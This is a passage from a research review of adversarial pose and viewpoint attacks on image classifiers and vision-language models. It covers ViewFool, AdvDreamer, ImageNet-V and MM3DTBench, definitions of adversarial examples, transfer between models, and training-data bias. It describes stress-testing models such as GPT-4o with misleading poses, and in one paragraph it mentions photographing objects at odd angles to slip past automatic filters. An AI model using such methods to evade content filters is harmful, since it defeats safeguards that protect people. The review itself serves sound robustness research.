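For their main test, Dong and colleagues returned to 3D models. They took 100 models of rigid objects in ImageNet classes, rendered 100 views of each from the upper hemisphere, and fitted a NeRF to each model's renders as if they were photographs. When a viewpoint misled the classifier in the NeRF, they could render the original model from exactly that viewpoint, a check that real objects did not allow. If the error disappeared, the NeRF had caused it.

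The attacks targeted ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.72% of the views used for fitting and ViT-B/16 classified 79.28% correctly, so each got about a fifth wrong before any search. The table gives attack success rates, the share of images that the classifier got wrong. "Sampled viewpoints" are 100 draws per object from the final distribution, and "best viewpoint" is the centre of that distribution.

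| Classifier | λ | Sampled viewpoints, NeRF | Best viewpoint, NeRF | Best viewpoint, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0 | 85.02% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 82.14% | 92% | 88% |

The last column is the best evidence that the viewpoint causes the errors. With λ at 0.01, ResNet-50 misclassified 98 of the 100 objects in the NeRF and 91 in the original model from the same viewpoints. At least seven of the 98 errors must therefore come from flaws in the NeRF, but most also occur without those flaws. For comparison, viewpoints drawn at random from the same range misled ResNet-50 53.98% of the time.

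Rotating the camera misled ResNet-50 more often than shifting it. When the search could only rotate the camera, the best viewpoint still misled ResNet-50 on 96 objects in the NeRF and 92 in the original model, compared with 67 and 46 when the search could only shift it. Even when Dong and colleagues allowed no shifts and limited rotation to 45 degrees of yaw, 7.5 of pitch and 17.5 of roll on either side of the middle, the best viewpoint in the NeRF misled ResNet-50 on 79 objects.

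They then varied λ, again with ResNet-50, to see what the entropy term contributes. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the angles in the final distribution.

| λ | Sampled viewpoints | Best viewpoint | Spread of yaw | Spread of roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.01% | 96% | 4.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.0001 | 90.69% | 97% | 6.8° | 3.4° |
| 0.001 | 90.63% | 98% | 15.7° | 6.6° |
| 0.01 | 88.79% | 98% | 21.6° | 7.5° |
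| 0.1 | 88.85% | 98% | 22.2° | 8.0° |
| 1.0 | 77.00% | 92% | 23.9° | 9.2° |

When λ increases from 0 to 0.01, the spread of yaw grows almost fivefold, while the success rate of sampled viewpoints drops by only about three percentage points. So the misleading viewpoints form broad regions, much like the traps Hamdi and Ghanem mapped around their 3D models. The entropy term's benefit for real pictures is less certain. On the original models, it raised success from 77 to 88 of 100 objects for ViT-B/16, but only from 87 to 91 for ResNet-50, which is a small difference.

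The viewpoints found with ResNet-50 at λ = 0.01 also misled nine other networks, at rates from 59.62% for Swin-B, a transformer, to 90.37% for Mixer-B, which is neither a transformer nor a convolutional network.

### Photographs of real objects

To test their method on real objects, Dong and colleagues took 100 phone pictures of each of eight objects on white paper, which kept the background simple. The objects were two warplanes and a school bus (presumably models or toys), a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. The researchers fitted a NeRF to each object and used it to search for viewpoints that would mislead ResNet-50. They then filmed the object by hand from around the most misleading viewpoint found and took 100 frames from the video.

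ResNet-50 mislabelled every frame of one warplane, the bus, the keyboard and the shoe. It also mislabelled 99% of the frames of the loaf, 95% of the pineapple and 81% of the other warplane, but none of the orange. The orange is probably an exception for the same reason as Leclerc and colleagues' tennis ball. The wrong labels often matched those ResNet-50 gave the NeRF renderings. It labelled the bus "harmonica" with a confidence of 0.996 in the rendering and between 0.39 and 0.69 in the photographs shown. One warplane, however, was labelled "pinwheel" in the rendering and "mower", "chime" or "go-kart" in the real frames.

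Four more objects, photographed without the white paper, gave similar results. ResNet-50 labelled a traffic light that it had recognised with 0.98 confidence as a "canoe", and a street sign as a "cinema".

These are real photographs of the objects that the program searched. Earlier work had no such photographs, except in Leclerc and colleagues' room. Still, the 100 frames of each object come from one short film and resemble each other, so the test amounts to a dozen cases rather than hundreds. The researchers also did not film the objects around randomly chosen viewpoints, so the test does not show how many errors a careless camera position causes by itself.

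### ImageNet-V

Eleven hours per object is too slow for testing many classifiers, so Dong and colleagues also made a fixed set of images, ImageNet-V. For each of the 100 modelled objects, they drew 100 viewpoints from the distribution found with ResNet-50 and used the NeRF to render the object from each viewpoint on a white background.

A 2022 study tested 40 classifiers on the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V. Most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large transformer trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images. Another large transformer, Swin-L, scored 47.40%. Larger networks usually did better than smaller ones of the same type. Training on images with adversarial pixel changes gave poor results, as did two methods that add distorted images to the training data.

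ImageNet-V is deliberately unfair because its viewpoints were chosen to mislead one particular network. ResNet-50 and similar networks are likely to score worse on it than on viewpoints chosen to mislead a different network. Its images also contain any flaws in the NeRFs used to render them. ImageNet-V is therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often one would fail in practice.

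*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians and used a faster kind of NeRF, mainly to produce training images.

### A search that starts from one photograph

ViewFool needs the object itself, or at least 100 pictures of it. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe AdvDreamer, a program that needs only one photograph and produces each test image with a chain of existing AI models. They presented the work at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, in October 2025.

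AdvDreamer first cuts the object out of the photograph with a segmentation model and fills the hole in the background with an image generator. TripoSR, a network trained to predict an object's 3D shape from one view, then reconstructs the object so that AdvDreamer can render it in a new pose. Another generator puts the rendered object back into the scene and adds suitable shadows. The camera does not move, so strictly speaking AdvDreamer searches over object poses rather than camera viewpoints.

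The search varies six parameters: yaw, pitch, roll, horizontal shift, vertical shift and size. According to the supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), yaw covers the full circle, but pitch may change by only 20 degrees either way and roll by 10, so a car can face any direction but stays nearly upright. Size ranges from half to one and a half times the original.

The program searches for images that are both misleading and natural. It measures how misleading an image is with the two encoders of a vision-language model, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and text match. It compares the image with a phrase for every label, such as "a photo of a forklift", turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax, and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Many vision-language models contain such encoders, so images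 found by searching against one model may also mislead others.

Without a measure of naturalness, the search drifted towards distorted shapes and objects floating in the air. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained a network to rate images for realism and physical plausibility on a five-point scale. The network learned from ratings that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated and volunteers corrected.

The paper describes the network as closely aligned with human judgement, but the agreement reported in the supplement is modest. On 175 test images, the network's rating was within one point of the human rating 67.82% of the time. Two ratings chosen at random, with all five grades equally likely, would be that close 52% of the time.

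### How CMA-ES moves the search

AdvDreamer also describes its candidates with a Gaussian and a tanh, but it updates the Gaussian with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Ruan and colleagues chose it because the image generators involve many random steps, which makes it hard to backpropagate through them.

In each round, the program draws a batch of poses and makes an image for each. It selects the ten images that mislead the model most, then keeps the five most natural of those. The average of their poses becomes the new mean, so the size of the loss affects only the ranking. ViewFool instead uses the loss as a weight.

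The shape of the Gaussian then changes according to

Σ ← (1 − η₁ − η₂) Σ + η₁ p pᵀ + η₂ Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

Σ without an index is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each parameter varies and how the parameters vary together. The vector yᵢ points from the old mean to the i-th selected pose, and wᵢ is that pose's weight, one fifth. The vector p is a running average of the mean's recent moves, and the learning rates η₁ and η₂ set how fast the matrix changes. The second and third terms stretch the Gaussian in directions that have recently worked. If a chair misleads the model only when it is both turned away and small, the Gaussian can stretch in the direction that combines those two changes. ViewFool cannot represent this combination because it treats the parameters as independent.

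The attack stopped improving after about 15 rounds, so Ruan and colleagues ended the search there. The whole search takes about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, compared with 11 hours per object for ViewFool.

### What AdvDreamer found

For classification, Ruan and colleagues started from 300 pictures in 30 ImageNet categories. They searched for viewpoints that would mislead six models from the OpenCLIP and BLIP families, all trained on images with captions. Low accuracy in the table means a successful attack.

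| Model | Original image | Ten poses sampled from the distribution | Pose at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.4% | 50.9% | 15.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.0% | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 49.1% | 15.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is much larger than in ViewFool's results. The models misclassify more than four in five images at the centre of the distribution, but classify about half correctly when poses are sampled around it. AdvDreamer seems to find narrower regions of misleading poses than ViewFool does, or else its final distribution is too wide.

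Ruan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about pictures. They had no access to GPT-4o's encoders, so they used OpenAI's CLIP to search for misleading viewpoints and gave GPT-4o the resulting images. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 75.4% on the original photographs to 50.3% on the poses at the centre.

### How much of the failure is in the image

An image from AdvDreamer can mislead a model either because the object is in a difficult pose or because the chain of generators drew it badly. Bad drawing is a greater risk here than with a NeRF. A photograph shows only one side of an object, so when the search turns the object round, TripoSR has to generate the back without an image of it.

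Ruan and colleagues tested misleading poses with real objects. They photographed 12 objects, including a fire truck, a laptop and a water jug, ran AdvDreamer on the photographs with OpenCLIP as the target, and filmed the objects in the poses it found, producing 3,807 frames. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, once with multiple-choice questions and once with true-or-false questions.

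| Images | OpenCLIP, accuracy | OpenCLIP, confidence | LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | LLaVA-1.5, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pose | 100% | 0.892 | 83.3% | 100% |
| Generated by AdvDreamer | 0% | 0.003 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Real object in the copied pose | 51.3% | 0.413 | 33.6% | 45.1% |

They conclude that the pose, not poor image quality, causes the failures. The OpenCLIP figures support only part of this conclusion. If the pose alone were responsible, OpenCLIP should have misclassified the real objects almost as often as the generated images, but it recognised the real objects in about half of the frames.

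The 51.3% is an average of results that varied widely by object. In the supplement's breakdown, OpenCLIP recognised the water jug in none of the frames, the trash bin in 0.4% and the fire truck in 1.0%. For these three, a change of pose was evidently enough to cause misclassification. But OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, though it had failed on the generated images of both. Those failures came either from flaws in the images or from a pose so specific that the film did not include it.

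Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between generated and real images and to imprecise camera positions, but their test can't separate the two causes. Dong and colleagues' check on the original 3D models could separate them because both pictures had the same viewpoint, and the rate fell only from 98% to 91%. Image flaws therefore probably explain a larger share of AdvDreamer's errors than of ViewFool's.

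When Ruan and colleagues switched off the naturalness network, OpenCLIP's accuracy on sampled poses dropped from 54.0% to 48.6%, and GPT-4o's rating of the images for realism fell from 2.52 to 1.60. Some of the attack's success without the network therefore probably came from flaws in the images, and the network can only have removed the flaws it could detect. Random poses lowered the same OpenCLIP model's accuracy from 98.0% to 62.6%, but it is unclear how much of that loss comes from the pose. A simple control would be to send each photograph through the whole process without turning the object.

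### MM3DTBench

Ruan and colleagues built MM3DTBench, a test for vision-language models, from 215 of the hardest images. Some are generated, and the rest are photographs of real objects in the copied poses. Each image comes with a question about an object in a stated place, such as the one on the right side of a table. The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing from four options, such as washing machine, remote, oven and microwave.

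GPT-4o did best of the 13 models, scoring 69.30% on multiple choice and 47.44% when answering in its own words. Claude 3 scored 35.81% and 24.19%. The lowest-ranked model, LRV-Instruction, scored 23.70% on multiple choice, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show how current models would do. The benchmark also doesn't include the same objects in their usual poses, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors are due to pose.

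The supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* also compares images from different methods on the classes that they share. ViewFool's images misled OpenCLIP 45.4% of the time but GPT-4o only 4.5% of the time, while AdvDreamer's misled them 82.0% and 38.4% of the time. The comparison probably favours AdvDreamer because it searched against vision-language encoders, while ViewFool usually searched against ResNet-50. Even so, it is a reason to treat the ImageNet-V scores as a measure of the classifiers of 2022. Two collections of real photographs with unusual poses and viewpoints, gathered without an adversarial search, misled GPT-4o at most 2.0% of the time.

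### Gaussian splatting and robot control

Most researchers who reconstruct scenes from photographs have since moved from NeRFs to Gaussian splatting. According to *NeRF* (2022), a review with a later update, this method represents a scene as a set of soft-edged 3D blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them. The method is typically much faster than a NeRF and gives slightly better pictures, but it takes more memory and storage. The renderer is also differentiable, so a viewpoint search built on it might be able to use ordinary gradients and finish much sooner than ViewFool.

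However, most attacks with Gaussian splats use them to design objects or camouflage that mislead a model from many viewpoints. *AdvScene* (2026) lists four such attacks. *AdvScene* itself measures how the effect of an adversarial patch, a pattern added to a scene to cause errors, varies with viewpoint, distance and apparent size. It keeps the patch fixed and does not search for viewpoints at which a model fails on an unaltered object.

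*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks that tamper with the reconstruction itself. A blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction, and one of the attacks, CLOAK, uses this to hide patterns that appear only from certain angles. The tampering causes the model's errors from those angles, so a photograph of the real object from the same place would not reproduce them.

The recent work closest to ViewFool tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Eva-VLA* (2025) searches for physical changes to a simulated scene that make such a model fail its task, using 10 samples in each of 50 rounds, and compares the result with random changes and with the unaltered scene. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes not chosen by such a search cut the success rate from over 90% to below 30%. Both sets of tests measure whether the robot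 completes its task, and it can fail even when the model recognises an object correctly, for example if the model misjudges where to reach for it.

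## The case that pose failures are adversarial examples

Researchers who search for misleading poses usually describe the search as an attack. Alcorn and colleagues call the poses they found adversarial examples, and Ruan and colleagues treat turning or shifting an object as an adversarial attack on the model. The mathematics supports them. In a standard pixel attack, the attacker takes an image x with the correct label y and looks for the change δ that gives the highest loss:

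max L(f(x + δ), y), where δ is no larger than ε.

In a pose attack, the loss depends on the pose w instead:

max L(f(R(w)), y), where w lies in the permitted range.

Pose failures differ from other adversarial examples only in which changes are permitted. In both cases, the picture still shows the same object, but the classifier mislabels it, sometimes with high confidence, and other classifiers often fail on the same picture. Dong and colleagues add that collections of photographs from varied angles cannot measure a model's worst-case performance, which a search can at least estimate. The worst case matters a great deal if the classifier helps steer a car.

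### Definitions of an adversarial example

The narrowest definition covers only pixel changes that are too small to notice, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, spell out the usual version. An adversarial example x′ for an image x must get a different label from x, and it must look similar to x. Nobody has a formula for what looks similar to a person, so researchers replaced the second condition with a limit on the distance between the images:

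‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The distance is the largest change to any pixel value if p is ∞, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes if p is 2. Images within a small ε of each other look alike, but images that look alike may be much further apart. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a picture by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but the pixel values change sharply wherever a dark area meets a light one, so the distance is large.

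Gilmer and colleagues prefer a definition by Goodfellow and others, under which an adversarial example is any input an attacker designed to make a model err. The input need not resemble another image or be unusual.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) relies on human judges instead. It proposes a contest in which defenders submit a program that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains, and attackers submit any picture. An attacker wins if, for example, all the judges agree that the picture shows a bird and the program confidently answers "bicycle". A program that always abstained would never lose, so the rules also require correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The paper lists three ways to find winning pictures: small pixel changes, spatial transformations such as rotation, and guess-and-check (trying promising pictures until the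 program gets one wrong).

Later papers define "unrestricted" in different ways. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses it for large, visible changes that do not affect what people recognize in the picture. *SCOOTER* (2025) also drops the limit on pixel distance, but requires the change to be imperceptible.

### Rotating and shifting a flat picture

Engstrom and colleagues set the main precedent for treating a change of pose as an attack. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels in each direction. The network labelled 75.96% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 63.39% after one random change to each photograph and 47.83% when they tried ten random changes to each and kept the worst. A grid search over 775 combinations of angle and shift lowered accuracy to 31.42%.

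Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, which might have removed part of the object. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture, using a network trained on bordered pictures. That network's accuracy under grid search was even lower, at 15.38%.

They then trained new networks on rotated and shifted photographs.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | One random change | Worst change in the grid |
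|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random changes added | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten random changes added | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

The second row is the best evidence for the adversarial account. The training pictures covered the whole range of angles and shifts, and the network handled random changes better, but its worst-case accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Missing angles can't explain the remaining errors. Training on the worst of ten changes from the same range helped much more.

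Other results suggest that errors from rotation and from pixel changes have different causes. Training against pixel attacks did little to protect networks from rotations and shifts. It reduced worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and raised it only from 2.80% to 6.02% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Following the gradient, the standard way to find harmful pixel changes, was also a poor way to find harmful rotations and shifts. After 200 steps, ResNet-50's accuracy was 63.12%, about the same as after a single random change. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them.

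Alcorn and colleagues object that tests using rotated photographs cannot reveal failures like the overturned bus, since a rotated photograph still shows the same side of the object. Dong and colleagues measured the difference by restricting ViewFool to camera movements that only rotate, shift, enlarge or crop the image. ResNet-50 then misclassified 85 of 100 objects from the best viewpoint found, compared with 98 in the full search. These two-dimensional changes may therefore account for many of the failures, although ResNet-50 had probably misclassified some of the 85 objects before the camera moved.

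### Who could control a pose or a camera

Goodfellow's definition requires an attacker, so it matters whether anyone could carry out a pose attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, their knowledge of the model and what they are free to do. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an ordinary image and may change it only in ways that people cannot detect.
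- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, but it must still show the same thing, such as the same person.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may supply anything that looks genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may supply anything with the required content, such as a picture of any cat.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may supply anything at all.

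Turning a particular bus is a content-preserving perturbation, while a picture of any bus the attacker chooses is a content-constrained input. A slightly tilted bus might also pass as non-suspicious, but a bus on its roof probably would not. *SoK* (2024) builds on these situations with a formal game between attacker and defender. The attacker can use a test to check that an input obeys the rules. For poses, the test would have to check whether people can still recognise the object.

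Gilmer and colleagues found no real system where attackers would need to make changes people can't notice, but they found several where attackers make obvious ones. For instance, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright filters.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss an example close to a pose attack, which is knocking over a stop sign. They argue that this would be much easier than subtly altering the sign to fool a self-driving car, a threat that papers on pixel attacks often warn about. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and already happens. It may not cause a classification error in the usual sense, because a fallen sign may no longer face the road, and a human driver could miss it too. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even when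 there is no attacker.

Most objects on a road are harder to control. The carmaker decides where the car's camera goes, and few attackers can overturn a school bus. People who take their own pictures have far more control. Someone who wants to post a forbidden image could photograph the object from an odd angle to get past an automatic filter, as long as viewers still recognise it. Such an attacker may not need a search program. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, with ordinary things such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

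### How much the search adds

A pixel attack depends on choosing the change carefully. In a passage where he disagrees with his co-authors, Goodfellow notes that the fast gradient sign method picks its images from a set with zero volume, so random sampling would practically never hit them. If pose failures were like this, random poses would rarely cause errors.

In ViewFool's main test, ResNet-50 misclassified 19.28% of the ordinary views, 53.98% of the random views, and 98% of the objects at the best viewpoint the search found. Random views therefore account for 34.70 percentage points of the increase in error, and the search accounts for another 44.02. AdvDreamer's figures are very similar. Random poses lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 35.4 points, and the poses at the centre of the search's final distribution lowered it by another 44.6.

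The table compares error rates in four experiments. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the rate is a mean for ordinary views and a median for random poses, so the difference between them is approximate.

| Experiment | Ordinary views | Random changes | Worst change found | Added by random changes | Added by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 36.6% | 68.6% | 12.6 points | 32.0 points |
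| Dong and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 54.0% | 98.0% | 34.7 points | 44.0 points |
| Ruan and colleagues, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 35.4 points | 44.6 points |
| Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3 | 16.8% | 96.9% | at most 100% | 80.1 points | at most 3.1 points |

In Alcorn and colleagues' experiments, classifiers mislabeled randomly posed objects so often that searching for a pose could help only an attacker who wanted a particular wrong label.

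The 44-point gap for ViewFool overstates what its search contributes. The rate for random views is an average over 100 viewpoints per object, whereas the 98% is based on one viewpoint per object, chosen to cause an error. Keeping the worst of a few random viewpoints would also raise the error rate. Suppose that ResNet-50 failed on 53.98% of the random views of every object. It would then have about a 2% chance (0.4602⁵) of getting all five of five random views right, so five tries per object would match ViewFool's 98%. Real objects vary, and one like the orange, which ResNet-50 never misclassified in the filmed test, might need far more than five. But ViewFool renders 5,000 images per object, so a fair comparison would use the worst of 5,000 random viewpoints.

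A fairer comparison uses viewpoints sampled from ViewFool's final distribution, again 100 per object. ResNet-50 misclassified 88.79% of these, 34.81 points more than for random viewpoints, so the search clearly found regions that are worse than average. With AdvDreamer, the error rates are 46.0% for sampled poses and 37.4% for random ones. The difference is only 8.6 points, so most of AdvDreamer's advantage comes from the single pose at the centre of the distribution. Such a narrow peak is typical of an adversarial example, but flaws in the generated images could also cause it.

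The difference between random and searched poses also affects what a defender can do. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, the inputs it produces come from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Random poses are inputs of this kind. A search, however, depends on the model, and the attacker can run it again after the defender retrains. Errors on random poses therefore look like an ordinary mismatch between training and test images, and only the additional errors found by the search require an adversary.

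### Transfer and its base rate

Alcorn and colleagues call transfer the most important property of adversarial examples, since it lets an attacker find errors with one network and use them against another whose workings are secret. To test whether pose errors transfer, they took, for each object, 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 0.9 confidence and gave the images to two other ImageNet classifiers. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

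AlexNet's high error rate on random poses explains most of this apparently near-perfect transfer. In another experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects, so selecting poses that had fooled Inception-v3 raised AlexNet's error rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. They don't report ResNet-50's error rate on random poses, but it is probably high too, since Inception-v3 misclassifies about 97% of them.

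They also tested YOLOv3, which locates and labels objects in a picture. It learned from MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with 80 classes, so the test used only the 13 objects that belong to classes in both collections and that YOLOv3 recognised well in upright views. YOLOv3 correctly labelled 24.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, compared with 81.03% of random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and confidently. The results varied by object, with YOLOv3 recognising the school bus in 4 of the 1,350 misleading poses and the umbrella in 907.

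The gap between 24.5% and 81.03% shows that the two systems tend to fail on the same poses. It is weaker evidence that the poses found by the search are special. About 97% of random poses fool Inception-v3, so the poses that fool it are close to a random sample of all poses, except that they were also selected for high confidence. YOLOv3's error rate on random poses is therefore probably close to 75.5%. The poses that Inception-v3 classifies correctly are the unusual ones, and they tend to place the object close to the camera.

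Transfer is easier to detect when a model misclassifies fewer images with random poses. Ruan and colleagues tested BLIP ViT-B/16 on images that AdvDreamer had found with OpenCLIP. BLIP misclassified 69.3% of those at the centre of the distribution, compared with 44.0% of images with random poses. When AdvDreamer searched against BLIP directly, the rate was 82.7%, so about two thirds of the search's advantage over random poses transferred. Much less transferred to GPT-4o, which answered questions about images found with OpenAI's CLIP. Its accuracy fell by 25.1 points on those images and by 19.1 points on images with random poses.

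Dong and colleagues do not report random baselines for the nine networks in their transfer test. These baselines would probably matter, because the viewpoints found with ResNet-50 misled Mixer-B slightly more often than they misled ResNet-50. Mixer-B may just be bad at unusual viewpoints.

Shared wrong labels are more informative than shared failures, because two networks that each fail on nearly every pose will fail on mostly the same poses even if their errors are unrelated. In the test by Alcorn and colleagues, 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's had the same wrong label that Inception-v3 gave. A network choosing at random among the 999 wrong labels would match about 0.1% of the time.

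The real chance rate must be higher than 0.1%, because the networks give each object some wrong labels more often than others. One could estimate it by shuffling Inception-v3's labels among the poses of each object and counting the matches that remain. Matches above that rate would mean that the networks respond to the same features. That could happen without an attack, because all three networks learned from the same photographs and could easily make the same mistake if a bus on end really does look somewhat like a punching bag.

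A high base rate of pose failures makes the security problem worse. Goodfellow argues that errors matter when they are easy to find, shared between models and repeatable. An attacker who can put the object in any pose and will accept any wrong label could fool Inception-v3 or AlexNet without searching for a pose or knowing anything about the network.

### Which definitions cover pose failures

A limit on pixel distance excludes almost all pose failures. Turning a bus onto its roof changes most of the pixels it covers, and even a turn of a few degrees moves nearly every edge. The slight turn might meet the looser condition that the two images look similar, which Engstrom and colleagues wanted to extend to small rotations. The bus on its roof would not meet that condition. It also fails the requirement in *SCOOTER* that the change be imperceptible, at least if people can compare the picture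 with the original.

Goodfellow's definition covers any pose that someone chose to cause an error, whether by searching or guessing. A picture of a bus that overturned in an accident therefore doesn't qualify, even if it is identical to one in which someone chose the pose to cause an error.

Under the rules of Brown and colleagues, it does not matter where an image came from. The bus that Inception-v3 confidently labelled "punching bag" counts as an adversarial example if people unanimously recognise it as a bus. Many of the errors behind the 97% figure probably do not count, because Inception-v3 usually had low confidence when it was wrong, and a classifier that could abstain might have done so.

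None of these definitions specifies what causes the error. Dong and colleagues call their viewpoints adversarial but attribute the failures to how rare such views are in training sets like ImageNet. Ruan and colleagues likewise blame biased training data for the failures that different models share. A failure can be both adversarial and caused by gaps in the training data, because a search for errors will tend to find those gaps.

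## The case that pose failures are gaps in the training data

Several of the researchers who search for misleading poses favour the explanation that pose failures come from gaps in the training data. This explanation depends on two claims. The first is that photographers rarely record the poses that cause errors, and the second is that the same classifier would get those poses right if its training set had included them. Examining photographs can support only the first claim, so testing the second requires training experiments.

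The account also needs to define a missing pose. Exact poses rarely repeat, so a pose counts as covered if the training set has a reasonable number of pictures of that kind of object in similar poses. This is the account's weak point, because how similar the poses must be depends on how well the network generalises.

### How people photograph objects

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) call photographers' tendency to take pictures of an object in similar ways "capture bias". They cropped cars from the photographs in five collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection each car came from. It was right 61% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The most distinctive cars from Caltech-101 were mostly in side view, while PASCAL VOC's appeared from less usual angles. ImageNet's most distinctive cars were often racing cars, so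 viewpoint was not the only clue to which collection a car came from.

The collection used to train a car classifier also affected how well it worked on other collections. Torralba and Efros scored classifiers by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 out of 100 on that collection's own test pictures, but averaged 26.7 on five other collections. For one trained on PASCAL VOC, the drop was much smaller, from 35.2 to 32.6. This fits the idea that varied viewpoints help, but the collections also differ in their scenes and in how people labelled them. Comparing collections cannot reveal a habit that all photographers share. If no collection has overturned cars, a classifier could do equally well on all of them and still fail on a car on its roof.

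Researchers who label photographs with the object's pose have measured the habit more directly. *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) reports that three collections of car and aircraft photographs show vehicles from all sides. The camera's elevation and the tilt of the picture stay close to 0 degrees, however, because people often photograph vehicles from the ground. *Pose from Shape* (2019) describes a similar bias towards low elevations in ObjectNet3D, a collection of photographs of many kinds of object. *Every9D-22M* (2026) presents a collection with only a slight bias, towards views from the front and from a little above.

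The evidence for ImageNet itself is more piecemeal. *ImageNet3D* (2024) labelled the poses of objects in 200 categories chosen from the full ImageNet collection. It left out categories whose viewpoint hardly varies, such as oscilloscopes, which people usually photograph from the front. A count of poses for the 30 objects that Alcorn and colleagues tested would be more direct evidence.

Photographers' taste only partly explains the skew. For *HOT3D* (2024), headset cameras recorded people handling objects naturally, and the recordings still show a bowl mostly upright and a birdhouse mostly upright and from the front. Many objects have a usual orientation because of how people use them, so collecting more ordinary pictures would add few upside-down bowls.

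### Errors on untypical pictures

If the skew causes errors, a classifier should become less reliable as pictures become less like its training photographs. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found this pattern when they shifted pictures slightly. They first showed that the size and position of objects in ImageNet are strongly biased. By marking the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, they found that almost all were centred close-ups of the dog's face.

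They then shifted 1,000 ImageNet test photographs by a single pixel and checked whether the network's label changed. They measured how typical each photograph was by comparing it with the ten most similar training photographs, using ResNet50 features. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. A one-pixel shift also changed the label more often when the photographs were shrunk, from about 10% of the time near normal size to about 30% at less than half the normal width.

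These networks trained on randomly shifted crops of each photograph, so they could have learned that a small shift does not matter. They seem to have learned this only for pictures like those in the training set. Atypical photographs may also be harder for other reasons, since some show a distant dog among several other objects.

*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, also tested how orientation affects image classifiers. The researchers rendered each object in 12 random orientations on a grey background. They compared a classifier's accuracy on a random orientation with the share of objects it recognised in at least one of the 12, which they used as a stand-in for accuracy on the usual pose. The gap was large, but part of it comes from giving the classifier 12 tries. A classifier with a 10% chance of success on every picture, whatever the pose, would recognise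 72% of the objects at least once in 12 independent tries.

### The nearest-neighbour test

Alcorn and colleagues proposed that their misleading poses transferred so well between networks because the data is biased, or because the models are fragile and cannot handle even slight changes to familiar poses. They call these two hypotheses orthogonal, so both could be true.

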